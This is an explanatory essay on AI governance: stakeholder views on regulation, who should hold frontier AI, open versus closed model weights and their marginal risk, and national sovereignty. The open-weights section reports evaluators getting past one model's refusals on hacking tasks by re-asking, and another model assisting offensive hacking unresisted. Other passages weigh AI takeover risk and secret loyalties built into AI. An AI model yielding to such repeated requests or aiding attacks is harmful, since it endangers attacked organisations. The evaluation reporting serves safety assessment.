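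| | Concern | Stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were clearly less worried and wanted less demanding rules, but even they rated the mandatory requirements above "important" on average. A map running from "regulate" to "don't regulate" would put all four groups on the same side. The gap between businesses and NGOs was about half a point on a five-point scale. It might have been larger if the scale had gone higher, because many of the other respondents were close to the maximum.

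Technology companies appeared about 0.4 points less concerned about AI than other businesses, though the evidence for that difference was weak. They scored 4.06 on stringency and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results don't fit a simple version of regulatory capture, in which the industry asks for heavy rules to keep others out. However, Tallberg and colleagues did not compare large AI developers with small ones, so a few leading firms could still have sought such rules for that reason.

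The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, which the researchers measured with an index of start-ups, investment and similar indicators. As the index rose from its lowest value to its highest, a business's predicted concern fell from about 4.1 to 3.8 and its predicted stringency score from 4.4 to 4.1. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that businesses in such countries have more to gain from a permissive European market, while NGOs and unions there have seen more of AI's drawbacks. If that is right, businesses' apparent trust in markets partly reflects their commercial position, and a company's stance could change if its position did.

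The stringency score measures how demanding respondents wanted public rules to be, not whether they preferred public rules to private ones. The written comments are better evidence of that preference. Businesses tended to ask for more self-regulation, whereas PICUM, an NGO for undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to check compliance. The consultation also predates ChatGPT's release by more than two years, and a company can call a requirement important on a form and then lobby against it.

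### Bradford's three models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford compares governments rather than firms in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*. In an extract published by ProMarket (2024), she calls the American model of digital regulation largely market-driven, the Chinese model state-driven and the European model rights-driven. *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023), an interview with her by Groupe d'études géopolitiques, describes the American model as favouring free speech and innovation with little government interference, the Chinese model as using technology for political control, and the European model as using regulation to protect individual rights.

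"Market" and "state" describe who is in charge, while "rights" describes what the rules are for. China and the EU are therefore close together on the mode of governance, as they were in Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison, even though they differ in whom their public authorities answer to and what those authorities want to achieve. For example, China began to require labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, and the EU AI Act also contains labelling duties. It would be hard to tell from those two provisions alone which came from the rights-driven model.

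American measures since 2025 only partly fit the market-driven label. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, which fits the label well, but the state laws themselves depart from it. Dickinson cites a count of about 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. New Jersey created criminal penalties for deepfakes that year, and an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026. The federal government also intervenes in the market when dealing with China, as its November 2026 restriction on remote access to advanced chips shows.

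European policy has also moved. Birhane and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, explicitly advocated deregulation in October 2025, having earlier called only for "simplification". The Union's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems temporarily loosened European policy without letting companies write the law. However, the AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, in which companies take part, so private actors also help make the rules in the rights-driven model.

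Bradford's labels are still a fair summary of three regulatory traditions, and they explain why the same proposal can sound normal in Brussels and alarming in Washington. They are less reliable for predicting what a government will do next. In 2026, labeling the United States "market-driven" would correctly predict the federal government's hostility to state AI laws but not its export controls.

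## Who should hold the most capable systems

Locus of control is the question of who should hold and direct frontier AI, regardless of who writes the rules for it. Holding a system here means being able to run it, change it and deny others access to it. People who pay for a chatbot can use a frontier system but don't hold it, because the company can change the model or close their accounts.

Six answers cover most proposals. From many holders to none, they are:

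1. users at large;
2. many competing firms;
3. a few firms with government licences;
4. one national project;
5. one multinational project;
6. nobody, because governments have halted development.

### Users and firms

A group who call themselves AI optimists want to spread AI as widely as possible, with each person controlling their own systems. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a 2023 forum post, quotes their claim that AI has proved much easier to control than people feared, so the remaining question is who will control it. The optimists expect centralising research in a few companies to harm civil liberties and do little to stop determined wrongdoers.

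Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He also wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values and can check one another. In practice Meta and its competitors would still train the models, run most of the computers and choose what to release, so Zuckerberg wants everyone to use superintelligence but several firms to hold it.

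Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, or defensive acceleration, deals more with danger. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains the combination by describing what goes wrong when people drop one part of it. If they decentralise AI without strengthening defences, someone may cause a catastrophe or become a protector whom nobody can remove. If they build defences under central control, the centre may itself be the danger. If they try to stop progress altogether, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

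Buterin therefore wants people to build things like air filters, cheap virus tests, open-source vaccines and secure software. The easier it is for people to defend themselves, the less they need a powerful authority to do it for them. According to 80,000 Hours, the idea inspired a programme at Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator co-founded by Matt Clifford, who also co-led the first AI summit. Buterin shares e/acc's dislike of central control but not its indifference to what people build. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's founder, debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

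Licensing would keep frontier AI under private control but let a government limit how many developers have it. Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license developers of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke their licences. The number of licence holders would depend on how much a licence cost and how readily the agency granted one.

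### A single project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made an American Manhattan Project to reach AGI its top recommendation to Congress, as MeriTalk reported. The commission had in mind something looser than the secret state programme that built the atomic bomb. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, describes a public-private partnership, and a comment under the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* notes its reliance on multiyear contracts. Governments buy fighter aircraft this way from several companies that remain separate. A plan of that kind is closer to backing a few favoured firms than to creating a single national project.

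*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a fuller version of this plan, based on the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. Barnett and Scher, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, oppose the plan. The US government would first restrict exports and help companies protect their models, then take a leading part in development. It would probably use AI to automate AI research and so reach superintelligence. If the superintelligence did what its makers intended, the United States could shut down competing projects and perhaps force other countries to accept an American-led order.

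*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the best-known multinational plan, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and would order cloud companies to block them. Inside MAGIC, scientists with security clearances would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and would have to prove these safe before building more capable ones. *Taking control* (2023) likewise argues that the ban would let the consortium do its research without a race.

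Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the fusion experiment in France, as places where countries share equipment that none could easily afford alone. The comparison is only partly helpful. CERN has the largest collider because colliders are expensive, and no treaty forbids anyone else from building one. MAGIC's monopoly would depend on its members enforcing a prohibition against well-funded companies. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to this.

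They also identify a conflict between sharing the project and keeping it secure. They propose that many countries join the ban and receive the benefits, such as new medicines, while a small group does the most sensitive research. Like the chatbot customer, most members would have access to the results but no power over the system.

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners created in 1964, is a different precedent. It began under interim agreements, with votes weighted by investment. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends a similar structure in case the first AGI project becomes powerful enough to act as a world government. A coalition of democracies would run the project under a temporary arrangement, with fixed voting shares instead of one vote per country. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances that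 the project would not violate their sovereignty. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty in plain English.

"Multinational" therefore covers two quite different plans. MAGIC is meant to be open to every country, including China. A coalition of democracies would exclude China from the decisions, and the Chinese government might see little difference between it and an American national project. This matters a great deal to anyone who supports a joint project to end the race between the US and China.

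A monopoly could also be narrower than either plan suggests. In another proposal, Forethought suggests that an international project restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage others, such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible. If it is, someone could favor a single holder for some capabilities and thousands of holders for the rest.

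### No holder

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt. They want governments to first build an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments could build it without agreeing that they would ever need it. The halt would follow once there was enough political will, and might last decades, until researchers could justify confidence that development was safe.

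The halt postpones the question of who should hold superintelligence. Barnett and Scher mention a single scientific project similar to CERN as one way to resume development, but mostly leave that for later. The halt also leaves existing systems below the danger threshold with whoever has them, so its supporters can still disagree about whether those systems should belong to a few firms or to everyone.

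### What fewer holders would change

A small calculation shows the appeal of having few holders. Suppose each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of its system or letting terrorists use it. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is

*1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ*

If each holder carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the overall risk is about 10 per cent with five holders and about 33 per cent with twenty. Competition could also raise the risk per holder, since developers in a hurry take less care.

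The formula leaves out what a holder might do on purpose. One of twenty equally capable companies can't easily dictate terms to a country, but a sole holder of superintelligence might be able to. The formula also treats every failure as equally bad, although other holders might be able to contain the damage.

Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios for the coming years: the halt; the US national project; "Light-Touch", in which private companies go on much as they do now; and "Threat of Sabotage", which is close to the deterrence that Dan Hendrycks and others proposed. They use "lock-in" to mean that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

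| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Moving from private companies to a national project reduces the risk of misuse, because fewer people have access to the technology, but makes war and lock-in more likely. The risk of losing control stays high. A national project ends the race between American companies but not the race with other countries, so whether fewer holders means less racing, as is usually claimed, depends on which holders remain. Even the halt has a middling risk of lock-in, partly because someone could abuse the Off Switch for authoritarian ends.

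These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt and assume that it works. A failed halt, with secret projects and no public companies to watch, might deserve much worse ratings, and they do list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks.

Much of the disagreement over wide distribution is about whether defence can keep up with attack. In Zuckerberg's example of lawyers, the sides are evenly matched because both need the same skill. Biological weapons may be different. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive acceleration will work because such weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Buterin's air filters and vaccines are meant to change that, but they would have to be in place before the weapons were. Zuckerberg would rely more on controlling physical materials and on giving defenders more computing power than attackers.

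A balance of power could also collapse on its own. Meta's essay concedes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. In that case, a developer with 1 per cent of the world's computing power would outweigh the other 99 per cent combined. Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and others build enough computers to devote most of them to ordinary people's goals. That won't restore the balance if only one system has the efficiency gains. It might if competitors copy innovations within months, as he says they do now, but a system that never stopped improving could pull further ahead in those months.

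Buterin worries that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be inherently unstable. In a passage quoted in *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, he describes a similar problem on Ethereum, where users tried to stop any single piece of software from dominating the network. The most popular program's share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but only because people worked at it.

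### Should Western AGI projects merge?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging all Western AGI development into one project with leaving several. It examines the trade-off in more detail than most advocates of either side do, although it is, by its own description, a rough research note.

The first argument for a merger is that Western companies have reason to neglect safety when they compete. Forethought replies that regulation could restrain them without a merger. Competition also gives them reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products, and teams inside a merged project might still race each other.

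Supporters can add that pooling Western chips would increase the American lead over China. The project could then slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be especially valuable, and still stay ahead. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan. The pooled Western project might also suffer from bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could find it politically hard to pause, even with a large lead.

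The choice between one project and several also affects the risk of theft. With a single project, thieves would have fewer security systems to attack and the government would provide more protection, but the project would also be a more tempting target. If the government can protect one project, it can perhaps protect several, or require companies to protect themselves.

Forethought is more confident about the downside. It argues that a sole project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. Without commercial pressure to sell its best systems, the project could keep them to itself, leaving everyone else weaker. It would also become more entangled with the White House, because the president's attention would no longer be divided among several projects. All this would make it easier for a small group to give the AI secret loyalties and use it to seize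 power.

Careful design might reduce that danger. The project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought welcomes such ideas but considers them less robust than competition. A firm with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whereas a government can change a policy, and a project with enormous power might ignore it.

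The paper's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", though it stresses how uncertain this is. It also rejects the claim that rising training costs make a merger inevitable. If revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs. If one developer still looked likely to leave the rest behind, the government could make it sell competitors its older models, trained with a tenth of the computing power.

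The objection that policies can change also applies to Forethought's own preference. Rules that stop several companies from racing are government policy too, and fear of China could lead a president to drop them. Forethought admits that either arrangement depends heavily on a competent US government to go well. Its case against merging is therefore strongest for someone with a fairly specific amount of trust in officials, enough to let them regulate AI but not own it. That position is coherent, since a bad regulator usually does less harm than a bad owner.

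The conclusion also depends on the perceived risk from misaligned AI. The Forethought paper puts the chance of doom from it below 10 per cent, and acknowledges that the danger of an AI takeover might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Someone who put the chance at 50 per cent could be just as worried about a coup and still choose the merger if they thought it would make a takeover less likely. Barnett and Scher are far more worried about extinction, but they reject a national project because they don't think it would make a takeover less likely.

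### Two meanings of "centralised"

A "centralised" plan can mean one in which few actors would hold the technology, or one in which an authority above the nation state would make decisions about it. A global halt needs such an authority to inspect data centres and punish violations everywhere, but it gives nobody the technology. A national project gives the technology to one government and needs no international authority. MAGIC is centralised in both senses, while today's system of competing companies is centralised in neither.

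This is why the ordered list of six options works well only as far as the fifth. If the options formed a simple line, people who want wide distribution would prefer one holder to none, because one is closer to many. Social media polls that Buterin ran in 2023 suggest that people don't reason this way. He asked whether respondents would rather see highly advanced AI monopolised by a single body with a ten-year lead or delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. The samples were small and consisted of people who chose to answer Buterin, so they are weak evidence about the general public, but they show that some people prefer many holders to none, and none to one.

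Buterin's position mixes the two meanings. Critics told him that superintelligence might arrive before his defensive technologies were ready. He replied that he would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that a dangerous AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would support a device in industrial AI chips that lets them run only with fresh weekly signatures from three major international bodies. By withholding the signatures, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Consumer devices would be unaffected. Buterin regards this as a stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

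The holders of all four positions in the table take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Barnett and Scher, who see loss of control as the default outcome, are the most pessimistic.

| | Who should hold frontier AI | International authority |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | An American-led project | None at first; the winner sets limits for others |
| Buterin | As many people as possible | Able to pause industrial chips |
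| Hausenloy and colleagues | One multinational consortium | Able to ban all other advanced development |
| Barnett and Scher | Nobody until it is safe | Able to stop dangerous development everywhere |

Aschenbrenner and Buterin are furthest apart on who should hold the technology. Aschenbrenner would concentrate AI in one project, yet he favours international authority less than Buterin, who would spread AI widely. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win first and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks that plan combines the dangers of a race with those of central control. If the world has to restrict computing power, he wants every country restricted equally.

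## Open and closed models

Publishing a frontier system's weights, or trained parameters, is the quickest way to let many parties hold a copy. The openness axis ranks actors by how much of these systems they think developers should publish.

### Degrees of openness

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, records five levels of access:

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
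|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Nothing | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician |
| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's app or website | Inflection-1 |
| API access | Connect their own software to the model, which stays on the developer's computers | GPT-5.5 |
| Open weights, restricted | Download, run and alter the model within the limits of a licence | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Open weights, unrestricted | The same, for nearly any purpose | Kimi K2.6 |

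Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it fully open. Most of China's leading developers publish weights but withhold the training data and the code used to prepare it and train the model, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). An outsider can run such a model but can't check whether, for example, its training data included the answers to a test.

A developer can reverse any form of access up to and including an API. If it finds criminals using its model, it can close their accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends these options, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A restrictive licence deters only those who fear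 a lawsuit. A developer can't take back published code or data either, but other people would need a great deal of computing power to turn them into a working model.

### The arguments and what they assume

The argument against publishing the most capable models has four premises:

1. Some models can help people do grave harm.
2. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights.
3. The people who want to do the harm could not get equally good help elsewhere.
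4. Defenders could not use the same model to prevent most of the harm.

Good evidence supports the second premise. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without any resistance, according to The Decoder.

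The fourth premise is more disputed. Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems used to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, considers this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a hospital.

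Irreversibility strengthens the argument because it makes mistakes more harmful. When a developer wrongly judges a model safe, the harm from offering it through an API lasts until someone notices, while the harm from publishing its weights can continue for as long as people find the model useful. Someone who is merely unsure about the first premise therefore has a reason to wait.

The arguments for open release rest on different premises. The argument from competition is that rival hosts push a model's price down towards the cost of computing when anyone can host it, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. This restrains closed laboratories only if open models are good enough to replace theirs, which they seem to be for many purposes. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms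 To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Chinese open models are gaining ground with American companies because they are cheaper and perform well enough.

Another argument for open models is that outsiders can scrutinise them and use them for research. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. But according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. The benefit is therefore smaller for universities that lack this hardware.

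Open weights also make users less dependent on the developer. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and a government can build services on one without worrying that a foreign company will change or withdraw it. For these users, one of the main benefits of open release is its permanence, which worries its opponents.

### Marginal risk

The third premise calls for a comparison. In their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing how much risk an open model adds to the risk people already face from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. To do this, researchers have to specify a threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, show how the open model changes the risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues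 found that most research on misuse at the time did not do all of this.

Suppose 20 out of 100 would-be hackers can break into a test network with the tools they already have, and 26 can with a new open model. The model accounts for 6 of the 26 successful attacks. If defenders also use the model to repair some weaknesses, so that only 22 hackers get in, the net increase is 2.

By this standard, much of the recent evidence is incomplete. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That shows that criminals use open models, but not that the attacks would have failed without one. The same month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This is more worrying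 because it identifies a specific weakness, the delay between a fix and its delivery. To estimate the marginal risk, one would still need to know what the same attacks cost with other tools and whether browser makers could shorten the delay.

Comparing open models with closed ones of equal ability can also understate what openness adds, because the company behind a closed model can watch for abuse, which nobody can do with a private copy of an open one. Open models can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others.

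One weakness of the test is that its baseline moves, because each model that developers publish becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. Five releases could each add 4 successful attacks per 100 attempts and look acceptable, even though together they had doubled the hackers' success rate from 20 to 40 per cent. Someone who cares about the total would have to compare the latest model with the tools available on a fixed date. The test is also hard to apply to catastrophes that have never happened, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, because nobody can run a trial that gives the model to some people and not others and then compares how many pandemics each group causes.

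### How far open models lag

The marginal risk depends partly on how close open models are to the best closed ones.

| Estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

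For its May 2026 estimate of the lag, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day since January and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It compared models on a single index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This threshold is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

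AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

The true gap may be larger than either figure. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best systems. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured, so its result doesn't show how long open models will take to match those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged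 GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed those models by a wide margin.

The American restriction on remote access to advanced chips could widen the lag. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all access to overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

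A short lag between closed and open models supports the arguments about competition and independence, because customers of closed laboratories then have a real alternative. It also weakens the common reassurance that open models are too far behind to be dangerous. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards, though four months is not long for a hospital or a water company to do this.

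If several developers can publish models of similar ability, one that withholds its model prevents little harm, and releasing it would have a low marginal risk. An agreement among all of them to withhold such models would prevent much more harm. So a person can reasonably defend a particular open release and still want a rule against such releases, provided they think the other developers, many of them Chinese, would follow it.

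Some positions fall in between. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories commit to publishing capable models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators have assessed the risks. In return, antitrust law would let the laboratories cooperate on security. Under such a scheme, people would disagree about how long to wait before publishing a model and who decides when it is safe enough.

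### Fear of catastrophe on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Connor Leahy shared his fear, but in 2021 it was one of his reasons for defending open release. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built and published language models, and he argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed models to study. He has since campaigned to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

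People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe also disagree about open models. Yann LeCun has long been one of the best-known advocates of openness. The investor Vinod Khosla has said that China is a far greater danger than a sentient AI that kills everyone, so he opposes publishing America's best models, which China could then use.

People's views on publishing model weights, like their views on international rules, depend heavily on which catastrophe they fear. Those who fear misuse have a reason to keep weights private, while those who fear concentrated power have a reason to publish them. Fear of losing control of AI supports both positions, because publishing a model lets more people study how it might go wrong, but nobody can recall it afterwards.

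### Washington and Beijing

In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published AI plans three days apart, and both supported open models. *America's AI Action Plan* leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers but says the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models. It stresses their value to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and expresses the hope that American ones will become global standards. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared resources and lower barriers to using AI, along with security guidelines for open-source projects.

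The two plans differ sharply on global rules. China's plan supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. The American plan says international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and urges the government to counter Chinese influence in them. A government's support for open models is therefore weak evidence of its position on the level of governance.

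By late 2026 both governments had added conditions. The White House's voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release exempts American open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The scheme covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but open ones might face review later if they made a breakthrough, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). But the White House left open models off its list of 15 critical technologies in August 2026, as Stan noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

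The US government supports American open models but is less friendly to Chinese ones. In November, officials were considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese open models, although the government had not restricted that use.

China's position is less clear. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster notes that Xi turned next to security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness. That month, the Commerce Ministry was already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

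In October the ministry proposed export controls. Companies would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of any model that used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was known to have passed the computing threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3.

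The draft doesn't ban open release. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source projects might get automatic authorisation. Foreign customers could still use a controlled model through an API, but running it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, though which activities count is still unsettled. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), state media quickly indicated that the two companies could take their models abroad as usual. On this evidence, China still favours open models but wants the power to stop a particular release.

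### Principle or market position

Companies' views on openness often match their business interests. A developer with the best model can charge for access, and publishing the weights would let any cloud company sell the same product. A developer that is behind would lose less revenue by publishing and could gain more attention. Webster adds a reason specific to China, where a chip shortage makes it hard to serve customers while also training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own computers, so the developer needs fewer chips to serve customers.

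Meta fits this account fairly well. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for AI and said that selling access to models was not Meta's business. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a much stronger model, without its weights, though it has continued to publish other models. France's Mistral published its first models in 2023. In early 2024, when it had a product to sell, it kept the weights of its flagship private, but in December 2025 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3.

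The leading closed laboratories tend to publish the weights of models that don't compete with their best products. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about nine points higher on Epoch's index, slightly more than the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini. Laboratories also hold back their older models, partly because they fear that rivals will use them to train their own models.

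The same suspicion applies to investors. Khosla's firm invested early in OpenAI, while Marc Andreessen's firm, which campaigns for open models, has invested in Mistral.

But market position doesn't fully explain whether a company opens its models. ByteDance and Moonshot face the same chip restrictions, yet ByteDance keeps its top models closed and Moonshot publishes its own. ByteDance's huge consumer business could explain the difference in hindsight, but an explanation that can be adjusted this easily to fit each case doesn't predict much.

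Alibaba's choices are also ambiguous. It kept its best model closed in spring 2026, which Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributed to company strategy because other Chinese developers continued to publish theirs. In November, Alibaba again launched a flagship model without releasing its weights, but by then the government had proposed export controls, so the decision could have been commercial, political or both.

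Other decisions go against a company's commercial interests. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Pressure from Beijing may explain this, but Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also said that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. Hinton, who has no model to sell, opposes open weights at least as strongly as any company that has one.

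## National sovereignty and cosmopolitanism

Governments that run public services on open models often call this a matter of sovereignty, because no foreign company can then switch the service off. American officials also invoke sovereignty when they reject global rules for AI, and Chinese diplomats invoke it while asking for a larger role for the United Nations. The word has at least three meanings in AI policy:

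- legal authority, meaning that no body outside the country can make or overrule its AI rules;
- freedom to regulate, meaning that the government can in practice adopt the rules it wants, without a stronger country or a large company making it back down;
- self-reliance, meaning that the country has its own models, chips and data, or enough of them that foreigners can't cut it off.

A country can have legal authority, freedom to regulate or self-reliance without having the other two. Nobody disputed Canada's legal authority to tax digital services, but in June 2025 it dropped a tax on large technology companies after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Estonia lost some legal authority when the European Union adopted the AI Act, because it can no longer permit practices that the Act bans. But it probably gained freedom to regulate, since a company can threaten to leave a market of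 1.4 million people more credibly than one of 450 million. Self-reliance comes in degrees, since a government may own a data centre in its own country and still depend on another country for the chips.

Companies can threaten sovereignty too. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that countries must be careful not to cede their sovereignty to AI companies or the models they deploy (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, meeting transcript). Someone who shares that worry might support a treaty that takes away some of their country's legal authority to help it regain the freedom to regulate.

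### Moral and institutional cosmopolitanism

Only one form of cosmopolitanism is opposed to sovereignty. In his 1992 article *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge identifies three ideas that all cosmopolitans share: individual people ultimately matter, rather than nations, families or religions; every living person matters equally; and each person should matter to everyone, not only to their compatriots. Together these ideas make up moral cosmopolitanism. A moral cosmopolitan would consider a chatbot's dangerous medical advice just as bad when the patient is in Lagos as in Boston.

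Institutional cosmopolitanism adds that some authority should stand above states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cosmopolitanism describes several versions, including a world state, a federation with limited powers of coercion, and bodies that deal only with particular problems, such as war crimes. (Pogge's own vocabulary differs. He calls the ideal of a universal republic "legal" cosmopolitanism and uses "institutional" for the view that moral principles apply first to shared rules and only indirectly to individual conduct.)

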